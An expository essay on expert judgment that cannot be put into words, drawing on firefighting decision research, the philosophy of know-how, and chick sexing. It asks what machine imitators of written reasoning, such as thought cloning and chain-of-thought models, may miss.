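# Expert judgment that cannot be put into words, and what an imitator of written reasoning misses

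## Experts who decide well and cannot say how

Tacit judgment is judgment that a person makes reliably without being able to say what it is based on. Philosophers have argued over whether anyone could ever put such knowledge fully into words, and psychologists have studied it in people whose mistakes have serious consequences, such as firefighters and pilots. It has recently become relevant to engineering too, because machine-learning systems now learn from the reasoning that people write down, and a judgment nobody can state may never appear there.

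In the 1980s, the American research psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing fire commanders, on a US Army contract, about decisions they had made under pressure. His *Sources of Power* (1998) includes a much-retold case in which a lieutenant leads a hose crew into a one-story house to put out what looks like a kitchen fire at the back. They spray it and the fire roars back, which he finds odd. They spray again, with the same result, and retreat a few steps to regroup. He then starts to feel that something is wrong and, though he can't point to anything, orders everyone out. As soon as they leave, the floor where they had been standing collapses. The fire was in the basement, which the lieutenant had not known existed.

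The lieutenant told Klein that a sixth sense had warned him. In a recollection from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink*, reproduced in Fire Engineering's *Rapid Cognition*, Klein says the man believed that extrasensory perception had protected him throughout his career. Klein spent two hours taking him back over the events, and three facts came out. Water had done nothing to the fire, though it should have beaten down a kitchen fire. The living room was too hot for a small fire in another room, which the lieutenant could tell because he always kept his earflaps up to feel the heat. It was also too quiet, since a fire giving off that much heat should be loud. A fire under the floorboards explains all three facts. The hoses never reached it, its heat rose into the living room, and the floor muffled the noise.

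He noticed at the time that the water wasn't working, so he could put at least one cue (any feature of a situation that a judgment responds to, noticed or not) into words. But he could not say how the cues led to his order. He had no theory, of a basement fire or anything else, only a sense that this was not the fire he had taken it for. Klein offers two reasons why he could not describe what his experience had done for him. First, it had changed how the room looked to him rather than giving him facts he could cite from memory. Second, he was reacting largely to things that were *not* happening, which are harder to point at than things that are.

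In April 2008 a captain and a part-time firefighter died in Ohio when a section of floor collapsed and trapped them in a burning basement. The homeowner had told the crew where the fire was when it arrived, according to *A Career Captain and a Part-time Fire Fighter Die* (2009), a report by NIOSH, the US federal institute for workplace safety.

The lieutenant's story is decent evidence that a correct decision can come before any reason the decider can give, but much weaker evidence that heat and quiet are what moved him. Klein relied on interviews and observation and ran no experiments, as Collins notes in a review of the book, *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*. Collins was left unsure how good the experts' decisions were. Klein also says his team asked commanders for their best stories, and a lieutenant who pulled his crew out of a sound house on a bad feeling would have had no story to tell.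 The interview took place years after the fire, when both men knew where it had been, so two hours of questioning could easily have turned up cues that fit the ending.

Other commanders gave Klein less dramatic versions of the same answer. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, a talk to wildland firefighters, Klein (1995) recalled that the commanders in his first study, who had about 20 years of experience, each told him that they had never made any decisions and just followed procedures. Klein (2011) writes in *Insight* that when he asked one of them for the procedure manual, the man replied, "It's not written down. You just know." Klein came to call their method recognition-primed decision, which means seeing a situation as a familiar type and taking the first workable action it suggests.

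One of these commanders had sent his crew inside a burning house and saw no choice in the matter. Klein asked why he hadn't broken a window and hosed the fire from the back. He answered at once that this would push the fire further into the house, and that he would attack from outside only if, say, a neighboring building might catch fire. He hadn't stated this reason before, but Klein needed only one question to draw it out. The lieutenant's reasons took two hours to draw out, and nobody can be certain that they are the right ones. Both men "just knew", but it matters a great deal which of them is the more typical expert.

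### Copying a decision and copying the reasoning behind it

Suppose a fire department wanted a machine to learn from its best officers. The machine would be an *imitator*, a system that learns to produce what a human would produce in the same situation. The department could train it on two different kinds of material.

The simpler kind is a record of situations and decisions: this is what the officer faced, this is what he did. Researchers call training on such records behavioral cloning. The system adjusts itself until its choices match the recorded ones, and nothing in the procedure asks why the officer chose as he did. The richer kind adds what the officer was thinking at each moment. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, give a compact statement of the difference. Write $m$ for the mission, $o_t$ for what the demonstrator observes at time $t$, $th_t$ for the thought and $a_t$ for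 the action. Their system minimizes

$$\sum_t \Big[-\alpha \log \pi_u(th_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_t)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes errors by $\pi_u$, the half of the system that predicts the demonstrator's next thought. The second penalizes errors by $\pi_l$, the half that predicts the next action given that thought, and $\alpha$ sets how much the thoughts count. Without the thoughts, only an action term remains, which is behavioral cloning.

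A language model imitates text. It learns from enormous quantities of writing to predict how a passage continues, one small piece at a time, and it can answer a question because an answer is a likely continuation. Many current models also write a *chain of thought* before the answer, as if reasoning aloud. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes this text as containing intermediate hypotheses, calculations, revisions and verifications. Developers usually train these models further by rewarding good answers, so the chain is no longer pure imitation. But the models first learned what reasoning looks like on the page from human written reasoning, the steps a person writes down on the way to a decision or afterwards to explain it.

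### Why copy the steps

Imitating reasoning is attractive mainly because steps apply to more problems than decisions do. A problem nobody has faced may still break down into steps that people have taken many times. *Think or Not?* (2025), a study of how efficiently models reason, uses the equation 2x + 5 = 15, which can be solved by subtracting 5 from both sides and then dividing by 2. Someone who has never seen this equation has done both operations on hundreds of others. Splitting a task into smaller questions that can be answered separately and recombined is called *decomposition*, and much of the hope for imitating reasoning rests on it.

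There is a precise version of the argument. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from a puzzle: reasoning brings in no new data about the world, so why should it improve anyone's answers? Their example is the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries name the capital and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages do both. A model that has rarely seen A (the country) and C (the climate) together can still get from one to the other through B (the city), because

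$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

whenever knowing B leaves A with nothing further to tell about C. They prove, for a simple chain of variables in which the learner only ever sees neighbors together, that going through the intermediate links gives less biased estimates than jumping straight to the answer.

To test this, they built ten artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, trained small language models on samples that showed only one neighborhood of a world at a time, and asked the models about pairs of variables that had never appeared together. Models that generated intermediate variables first came much closer to the true probabilities than models that answered directly. The benefit almost disappeared when the training samples showed nearly the whole world at once. Generating intermediate variables also didn't help when the variables that appeared together were only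 weakly related, because the models then had no reliable steps to chain.

Hu and Clune trained systems to act rather than answer questions, using BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms in which an agent must find, carry and place colored objects while seeing only a small patch in front of it. One system learned from a million demonstrations with thoughts attached, such as "open red door to explore", and another learned from the actions alone. The system with thoughts learned faster and performed better in the end, and its lead grew as the test missions became longer or more complicated than those in training. A control with essentially the same architecture but no thoughts to copy also did worse, so the extra parameters don't explain the result. When the researchers supplied correct thoughts, the agent performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions.

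Written steps also give people something to inspect. After training an agent, Hu and Clune declared certain actions unsafe, such as touching anything red, and halted the agent whenever it stated in its thoughts that it would take one. This stopped almost all of the forbidden behavior without retraining. A reviewer who can see the steps may be able to find the bad one instead of only approving or rejecting the decision. Klein admires intuition but accepts much of this for people. He says in *Insight* that he would not want to fly with pilots who had forgotten their checklists.

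### When the deciding step is missing

All of this assumes that the written reasoning includes the *deciding step*, the point in a chain of thought that settles which option is taken. The BabyAI demonstrations did include it, because the demonstrator was a hand-coded program and Hu and Clune produced its "thoughts" by translating into English the internal state that caused its actions. People who write down their reasoning may leave the deciding step out. Hu and Clune acknowledge this when they warn that a system copying human thoughts might inherit "false yet persuasive rationalizations".

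That night the lieutenant would have written something like "kitchen fire at rear, applied water, no effect, applied water again, did not feel right, withdrew crew." Every line is honest, and the deciding step is "did not feel right". An imitator could learn to write those words in roughly the right sort of report without learning anything about when a room ought to feel wrong.

Klein's questioning improves the record a lot, but perhaps less than it seems to. The recovered cues are all comparisons: hotter than the lieutenant would have expected, quieter than it should have been. They depend on his expectations, which are not in the record. Firefighters also judge a roof by how it gives underfoot, but Klein notes that "to new firefighters, all roofs feel spongy."

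Prystawski and colleagues' results suggest one way such gaps might arise, though they were not studying experts. For variables that *did* often appear together in training, their models' direct answers were already close to perfect, so intermediate steps were unnecessary. Similarly, an officer who has fought thousands of fires may have seen cue and outcome together so often that he goes straight from one to the other, with no intermediate step to report. This is only an analogy, but if it holds, the judgments that experts have practiced most would have the least reasoning behind them to copy.

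Sometimes the expert does give a reason, but it is wrong. Near the end of the Gulf War of 1991, Michael Riley, the air-defense officer of the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, judged within about five seconds that a radar blip was an Iraqi missile, long before his instruments could distinguish it from an American aircraft. He held fire until they gave him its altitude, some 40 seconds later. The blip was a missile. When Klein's group pressed him on what had tipped him off, he said that the blip had seemed to accelerate, but the tape showed no acceleration. An analyst later proposed that the missile, which flew lower than the aircraft did, had stayed hidden in ground clutter for longer and so first appeared unusually far from the coast. This would look like a burst of speed. If that is correct, Riley responded to something real but misdescribed it. An imitator that learned his stated rule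 would watch for the wrong thing.

None of this shows how serious the problem is. In Hu and Clune's formula, the part of the system that chooses actions receives the observations as well as the thought, so it could still learn a judgment missing from the thoughts by imitating the expert's actions. That requires the data to include whatever the expert responded to, and a written incident report does not contain the heat an officer felt on his ears. However, another officer might have reached the same order through a longer chain of reasoning that can be written down. He might have reasoned that the water wasn't working, so the fire was probably somewhere else, and he should find out what was under the floor before standing on it any longer.

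Two questions remain. How much expert competence is like the lieutenant's, rather than like that of the commander who could give his reason as soon as someone asked? And what does an imitator of written reasoning lose when experts can't explain their judgment, given that it may learn that judgment from their decisions or work around it with steps that people can write down?

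## What makes knowledge tacit

One of the two fire commanders who "just knew" could give his reason when Klein asked, but the other needed two hours of help. Philosophers and sociologists have several explanations of why people know things they cannot say. These explain different conditions, and anyone who wants to write the knowledge down needs to know which applies.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. His best-known statement of the idea, from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) uses the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. He must still know how to coordinate his muscles, since he does it every time he rides.

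Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. We can know a thing by attending to it, which he calls focal knowing, or by relying on it while we attend to something else, which he calls subsidiary knowing. A blind man exploring with a stick relies on the jerks against his palm while he attends to the objects at the far end, and with practice he feels the objects instead of the jerks. We rely on the particulars to attend to the whole they make up, and we can usually describe the whole much better than the particulars. If Klein's reconstruction is right, the lieutenant relied on the heat and the quiet while he attended to the fire, so he could report only that the fire seemed wrong.

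Polanyi also thinks that nobody can focus on the particulars of a skill and perform it well at the same time. A player who looks at his bat misses the ball, and someone who attended fully to every element of a skill could not perform it at all. This limits what the performer can notice during the performance, but others may still find out the particulars. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and help in training, provided the learner then recombines them.

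The experiments Polanyi cites fit this modest reading. In one, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People began to anticipate the shocks but named the wrong syllables when asked. He says that in studies of this kind, people could readily observe the particulars in themselves once someone had identified them. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so they could never have reported it. The experimenters recorded the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times.

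Polanyi also makes a much broader claim, that all knowledge has a tacit part. He argues that a pupil always has to work out some of what a teacher means, and that definitions eventually depend on pointing at examples. This seems right, but it applies to a recipe for boiled eggs as much as to the lieutenant's order, so it can't explain why the recipe is so much easier to write down.

### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

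The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had described much the same gap earlier, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He attacked the view that acting intelligently means considering the right truths and then acting on them. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about how to apply the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too.

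The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument from these premises:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition. (This is *intellectualism*, the view under attack.)
3. To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one has to contemplate the proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself an action.

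Suppose a cook uses her knowledge of how to make an omelette. According to intellectualism, this is knowledge of some proposition $p$, so she has to contemplate $p$ to use it. But contemplating is an action, so she must also know how to contemplate $p$. That is knowledge of a further proposition $q$, which she has to contemplate as well, and so on forever, so she could never start cooking. Ryle rejects intellectualism because people do cook.

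Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the other premises are wrong. They argued that only intentional actions use know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a clumsy person who trips does not. But contemplating a proposition need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light acts on the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately contemplating it. Carl Ginet had already denied in 1975 that contemplation is necessary at all, since people turn a knob and push a door without putting into words that this will open it.

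The reply defeats the argument in this form. Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 by replacing "action" with "intelligent performance", because picking the right maxim for a situation can be intelligent even when nobody does it intentionally. Intellectualists can answer that such a performance is merely evidence of know-how, as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age, and that no further know-how has to guide it. This may stop the regress, but it doesn't explain what the stupid chess player lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that the whole modern dispute assumes a kind of mental state that Ryle would not have accepted. Both sides can accept that people act on knowledge without reciting it. In *Acting automatically* (2023), Hertzberg similarly concludes from the regress that some skills must work without instructions to guide them.

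Stanley and Williamson also have a positive account. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) reports it as the view that you know how to do something if you know, of some relevant way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it. This condition seems too easy to meet. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows the fact but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil has not grasped the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", that is, in the way a swimmer does. Critics suspect that this phrase just renames know-how, and *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick, 2015) argues that the notion cannot solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular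 system can already execute.

Whether know-how is knowledge of facts is a different question from whether anyone can write it down, so the dispute over the first matters less than one might expect when an expert can't explain a judgment. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, holds that learning to swim is learning a fact, but adds that some ways of thinking about things can't be acquired through description alone. He gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can act out how he fights left-handers and say "this is the way". The boxer may have stated a fact, but his sentence is useless on paper without the demonstration. Ryle denied that skill is knowledge of facts, yet thought that one can always state the reasons for a skilled person's success "in principle, if not in practice".

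### What the laser builders could not get from papers

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying in the early 1970s to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon-dioxide laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody in his study had built a working one from published articles alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people whose laser already worked, and some groups failed even with that contact.

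One difficulty was that an electrical lead had to be short. Some builders had kept it short because of how they arranged the parts, without realizing that its length mattered. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long a lead should be, so someone who followed the diagram faithfully could easily end up with a laser that didn't work.

The study covered few laboratories, and some were rivals that avoided telling each other too much. It is good evidence that the published papers left out something necessary, but not that they *had* to leave it out. One sentence was enough to pass on the point about the lead once someone understood it.

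In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins developed this distinction into a classification of three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated because of the relations between people. They may keep secrets, misjudge what the other person needs to hear, or not realize what they themselves know. *Somatic* tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how human bodies and brains work, as when a cyclist balances. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society's shared practices, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. His example is riding in traffic, which requires knowing what local drivers expect of a cyclist. He thinks only the collective kind cannot be made explicit at all.

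### Four reasons for the same silence

This classification concerns why knowledge stays unstated. Someone trying to record a judgment also needs to know what it would take to state it, and an expert who "cannot say" might be in any of four situations:

- Nobody has asked. The expert has a reason and would give it if questioned, like Klein's commander who explained why he hadn't hosed the fire through a back window.
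- The expert cannot state what the judgment rests on, but an observer can work it out, as with the laser lead.
- Someone could state it, but only at a length that nobody could use.
- Words do not carry it at all. Someone could read a correct description and still be unable to make the judgment.

Relational knowledge can fall under any of the first three, while somatic and collective knowledge are the main candidates for the last. Few real skills fit neatly into one category.

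### Sexing chicks

Chick sexing is a standard example of a skill that nobody can explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but visible differences such as the comb take a month to appear. A professional opens the chick's vent and examines a pinhead-sized bump called the bead for about half a second. Professionals sort up to 1,000 birds an hour this way, with over 98% accuracy. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) reports that experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* quotes a remark he collected: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

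Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the experts were seeing. Irving Biederman, a perceptual psychologist, had looked at 18 published photographs on and off for almost twenty years without working out how to tell males from females. He and Margaret Shiffrar observed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each photograph. The researchers then noticed for themselves that the beads were convex in males and concave or flat in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was diagnostic.

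They tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks, who sorted the same 18 photographs twice. Between the two attempts, one group spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and described the male bead as round, "like a ball or watermelon", and the female one as pointed or flat.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
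| 16 beginners without the sheet | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

The professionals had worked full-time for 24 years on average. After reading the sheet, beginners also tended to fail on the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

This doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace a career. The photographs came from articles illustrating rare and difficult types, and in a few of them the bead's shape was misleading. On a live bird, a sexer can also vary the pressure and watch the bead change. Weighting the photographs by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed beginners' to 89.8%. The design also had weaknesses, since the two groups of beginners came from different universities and the researchers tested their rule on the same photographs they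 had used to find it. The rule might be less accurate on new ones.

The rule also doesn't cover the whole skill. Sexers estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy in two or three months, but they needed years to learn the rare types, in which the bead's shape may not be apparent. One of them put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. An observer could work out how to judge the common birds, but learning the rare ones seems to require a long catalog. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest an album of pictures, which might teach in weeks the types that sexers would otherwise take years to encounter.

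Words were enough for the common birds because the readers could already recognize a round shape. There was still a gap between instruction and understanding, as Polanyi describes, but any adult could bridge it. Pavese makes the same point about programs, whose instructions only have to be broken down into operations the reader can already perform.

### Balance, grammar and virtue

Observers worked out the basic rule of balancing a bicycle long ago. A bicycle that leans at an angle $\theta$ will fall unless the rider steers into the lean. In a steady turn of radius $r$ at speed $v$, the turning and the pull of gravity $g$ balance when

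$$\frac{v^2}{r} = g\tan\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}.$$

A cyclist riding at half the speed has to turn four times as sharply for the same lean. With a lean of five degrees, the radius of the turn is about 29 meters at 5 meters per second and about 7 meters at 2.5 meters per second. Polanyi stated this rule in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and remarked that it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

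Harry Collins thinks speed is the only obstacle to riding a bicycle by following a written rule. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would fall so slowly that a beginner could work through the rule step by step. Engineers have also built robots that balance on bicycles by measuring the lean and computing a correction many times a second. Whether a judgment can be put into words therefore depends partly on the reader, since written instructions can't teach a human on Earth to balance, but a program, which is very like written instructions, lets a machine do it.

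The difficulty with grammar is different. English speakers shorten "Who do you want to see?" to "Who do you wanna see?", but most reject "Who do you wanna win?" as a short form of "Who do you want to win?" Few could explain why. Linguists have proposed that the contraction fails where the person asked about would come between "want" and "to", as in "you want *Anna* to win". They based this on speakers' judgments of many sentences, without needing the speakers to explain those judgments.

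Linguists can state the rules for one construction after another, but a language has a great many constructions. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) runs to more than 1,800 pages and still isn't complete, and no one could consult it in the middle of a sentence. The language as a whole is therefore the best example of a judgment that people can state only at unusable length. Native speakers exercise that judgment in every sentence they write, so their writing provides plenty of evidence of it even where nobody has stated the rule.

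The hardest of these cases is ethical. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. Suppose someone is good at judging when to tell a friend a painful truth. We could write rules for her, with exceptions for grief, bad timing and friends who have asked not to hear it. McDowell thinks that however carefully we wrote them, following the rules mechanically would eventually strike us as wrong in some case. On his view, she perceives what the situation requires, and she is no less rational for doing so without a formula.

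He supports this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. A pupil who has learned to add 2 might go on correctly up to 1000 and then write 1004, 1008, insisting that he is doing the same as before. Giving him another rule couldn't guarantee that he would continue as we do, because he might misread that one too. This is close to Ryle's point about maxims. But Wittgenstein's argument applies to arithmetic as much as to kindness, and arithmetic is a standard example of something people can codify. Ethics would be different if its exceptions never ran out, but the argument doesn't establish that they never do.

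Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued the opposite in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right actions had nothing in common that we could pick up on, our ability to do this would be a miracle. If they do have something in common, we should in principle be able to state it. A defender of McDowell could reply that the pattern may be visible only to people who already have moral concepts. "Don't be cruel" is an excellent rule for someone who can recognize cruelty, but perhaps no description in non-moral terms would pick out the same acts.

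This reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that words can never convey virtue. Words may convey it only to readers who already share most of the outlook, or a description for outsiders may have to be impractically long. Nobody has written a successful description for outsiders or shown that one can't exist.

### Why silence proves so little

The expert is silent in all four situations, so we can't tell from the silence which one we are in. The silence is evidence about the expert's ability to describe a skill, which is separate from the skill itself. Jerry Fodor distinguished in 1968 between knowing how to do a thing and knowing how to explain how one does it, and intellectualists use this distinction to deny that people must be able to verbalize what they know.

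Failed attempts by other people are better evidence, but they can mislead too. Poultry farmers had an economic reason to tell male chicks from female ones for centuries, but according to Biederman and Shiffrar, nobody found a perceptual basis for doing so until Japanese researchers did in the late 1920s. In 1900, that long record of failure would have supported the wrong conclusion that the skill was impossible. To show that a judgment can't be put into words, someone would have to write a good description of it with the expert's help, give it to capable readers, and find that they still couldn't make the judgment.

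Conversely, a rule that reproduces an expert's verdicts may not be the one the expert uses, just as an expert's own account may be wrong. The chick sexers said that they looked at the bead, but also that they matched birds to types. The correlation of 0.82 is consistent with bead shape largely determining judgments of the photographs, but it can't show how sexers judge a live bird in half a second.

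### Guessing, bias, instinct and insight

Guessing also produces answers without reasons, but it is less reliable than tacit judgment. How people feel about an answer is a poor guide to how reliable it is. Biederman and Shiffrar told beginners to use their intuitions, and the beginners scored about 60%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers think most of them took a prominent bead as a sign of a male, which is partly right. The people who anticipated shocks from syllables they couldn't name were exercising tacit judgment, though they might well have called it a guess.

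The same beginners also showed bias. They took large beads for male ones, so they repeatedly misjudged certain females whose beads were large but concave. A bias is systematic and can be as hard to put into words as good judgment, so it may feel the same to the person who has it. An interviewer who warms to candidates from his own college may simply feel that they are sound. The difference is whether the cue is a good guide to what the person is trying to judge, and only a comparison with the facts can settle that.

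Instinct, unlike tacit judgment, doesn't have to be learned. Anyone will pull a hand away from a hot stove. A recruit standing beside Klein's lieutenant would have felt the same heat but would not have known that it was too much for a kitchen fire. Grammar is a less clear case, since Noam Chomsky and his followers argue that children are born with part of what they need to know.

Sudden insight also arrives without visible steps, but the person can then state the idea, and others can check it. In August 1949 a grass fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, was overtaking a crew of smokejumpers, who parachute in to fight wildfires. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in front of him and lay down in its ashes while the main fire passed around him. He called his men to join him, but they ran on, and thirteen of them died. Nobody had taught Dodge to light such a fire, but he could explain afterwards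 that it left the main fire nothing to burn where he lay.

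## How experienced people decide by recognition

Wagner Dodge had to invent his escape fire on the spot, but experienced people can usually fall back on something they already know how to do. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes these more ordinary choices. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) studied how fire commanders choose between courses of action when they have almost no time. The textbook method is to list the options, score each one on every criterion that matters, and take the highest total, but the commanders mostly reported considering only one option. The researchers had guessed that commanders in a hurry would consider two, and had thought this hypothesis was radical.

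### From the first cue to the order

One of these commanders arrived at a plastics factory with smoke coming out of the front. He took it for a simple fire and aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. According to Klein, a person who recognizes a familiar type of situation gains four things at once. He knows which cues to watch, which here included the color of the smoke. He knows what to expect, in this case that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the seat of the fire. He knows which goals are plausible, such as putting the fire out rather than abandoning the building. And a typical action comes to mind without his having to search for one.

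The smoke stayed dark, so the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. His expectation had let him discover that he had misread the situation.

When there is time, the person also imagines carrying out the action in this place and looks for anything that would go wrong. Klein calls this mental simulation. If the person finds no problem, he acts. If he finds a flaw, he tries to fix it. If he can't, he rejects the plan and considers the next most typical action.

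Another commander went through several rounds of this in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign, and two of his crew were holding her by the arms and legs. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind with one buckle, and he ordered one brought out.

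He considered four options and never compared any two of them. The one he chose was not very good. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Afterwards he realized he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Mental simulation reveals only the problems a person thinks to imagine, and someone who takes the first workable option may never consider a better one.

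The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had already used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best. Klein and colleagues thought he had not explained how people find a workable option without generating a lot of bad ones. They argued that experienced people tend to think of a good option first.

### Three versions of the process

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, distinguishes three versions of the process by where the difficulty lies. In the simplest and probably the most common, the person recognizes the situation and does the usual thing. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, describe a crew leader who had brought 80 people down to a creek bed to escape a forest fire. Once they had rested, he noticed them looking around at their situation and ordered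 them to clear the brush, which would keep them from becoming alarmed and make room for their fire shelters, the small tents that firefighters lie under while a fire passes over. He said he hadn't deliberated at all.

In the second version, the person isn't sure what the situation is. He may test one explanation at a time, or build a story around each and see which is most plausible. At the same fire, a man responsible for the crews' health saw a tanker arriving with water for the showers. He knew that such trucks normally spray roads and often fill up from sources that aren't fit to drink, so he suspected the tank was contaminated. He asked the driver where the truck usually got its water, and the answer confirmed his suspicion. All his thinking went into working out what the situation was, and once he knew, he simply turned the truck away.

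In the third version, the doubt is about the action rather than the situation. A rescue commander found an unconscious driver trapped in a wrecked car while firefighters shouted for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. He noticed that the roof supports had snapped and realized that his crew could push the roof off and lift the man out. He spent a few seconds imagining the rescue, including the angle of the lift and how to support the man's back, then imagined it again. The plan worked both times in his head, so he gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

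### Which steps people can report

Klein's model is not mainly a theory of what people can say, but the cases suggest how reportable each step is:

| Step | What the person can usually report |
|---|---|
| Picking up cues | Some of them, often only under questioning, but rarely how they combined |
| Recognizing the type of situation | What type it is, but not always what made it look that way |
| Forming expectations | What should happen next, if someone asks |
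| Settling on goals | Usually the goal itself |
| Thinking of a typical action | The action, but not why it came to mind first |
| Mental simulation | The imagined sequence, often in detail |
| Accepting, repairing or rejecting | The decision and the flaw that prompted it |

The hardest steps to report therefore come early in a decision. The commander at the highway sign could explain why he had rejected the harness, but probably not why he had thought of it before the strap. There are exceptions. The man who turned away the tanker could explain his suspicion from the start, and the lieutenant whose crew escaped the collapsing floor couldn't even say what type of situation he was in. Klein and colleagues inferred that he had responded to a mismatch, because the heat, noise and water in that house didn't go together as they normally do.

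According to Taynor and colleagues, the model requires only that people rely more on recognition than on calculation and evaluate options one at a time. They say explicitly that it doesn't require unconscious processing.

### How often commanders decide this way

The 1988 report covers interviews with 26 commanders who averaged 23 years of experience. They described 32 incidents, mostly fires, in which the researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when someone could reasonably have done something else. Commanders made more than 80% of these decisions in less than a minute.

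Klein and colleagues classified 127 of the decisions (81%) as recognition. In another 11, the commander had to construct a new option. Only 18 (just under 12%) showed any sign of comparing options, though the report's discussion gives the number as 16. When commanders compared options, they usually based their decision on one overriding consideration, such as safety or speed. Specific memories also mattered less than the researchers had expected. The researchers found only three cases where a commander drew on one. In one case, a commander saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back.

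One fire was very different from the others. An oil tank ruptured and caught fire in midwinter at a rural pumping station, and the companies that came from six small towns had never seen anything like it. The chiefs argued over options for two days and took the third day off to plan. They then brought in consultants who had experience of such fires and could see at once what to do. This fire accounts for 22 of the 156 decision points but 8 of the 18 in which people compared options. Without it, the share of decisions made by recognition rises to 87%. Familiarity with the problem, rather than being a firefighter, therefore seems to let people decide without comparing options.

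The percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a decision. Commanders rarely felt they had faced a choice, and usually couldn't name an alternative even when asked. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes had to suggest the alternative themselves. If the researchers had included more moments when any trained firefighter would have done the same thing, the share of decisions made by recognition would have been even higher.

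In a 1987 follow-up, Roberta Calderwood and colleagues compared very experienced city commanders with relatively inexperienced ones. Taynor and colleagues report that the commanders weighed options against each other in less than 12.5% of cases, and that the novices deliberated over options more than the experts did. When the commanders did deliberate, they were mostly trying to work out what was happening rather than what to do.

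The wildland fire was a harder test for the model. Taynor and colleagues studied 17 decision makers who were coordinating thousands of people fighting fires that burned for a month. They coded 110 decision points twice, once for how the person understood the situation and once for how he chose the action. They called a decision recognition-primed only if he had not compared alternatives at either stage.

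| Study | People | Decision points | Recognition | Actions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City fires | 26 commanders | 156 | 81% | 12% |
| Wildland fires | 17 decision makers | 110 | 51% | 45% |

Part of the difference comes from the coding, because the earlier study would have counted a decision as recognition even if the commander had compared rival interpretations, as long as he then knew what to do. But that looser rule raises the wildland figure only from 51% to 55%. The setting probably matters more. The median decision at the wildland fire took between five minutes and an hour, and many decisions involved negotiating with other people.

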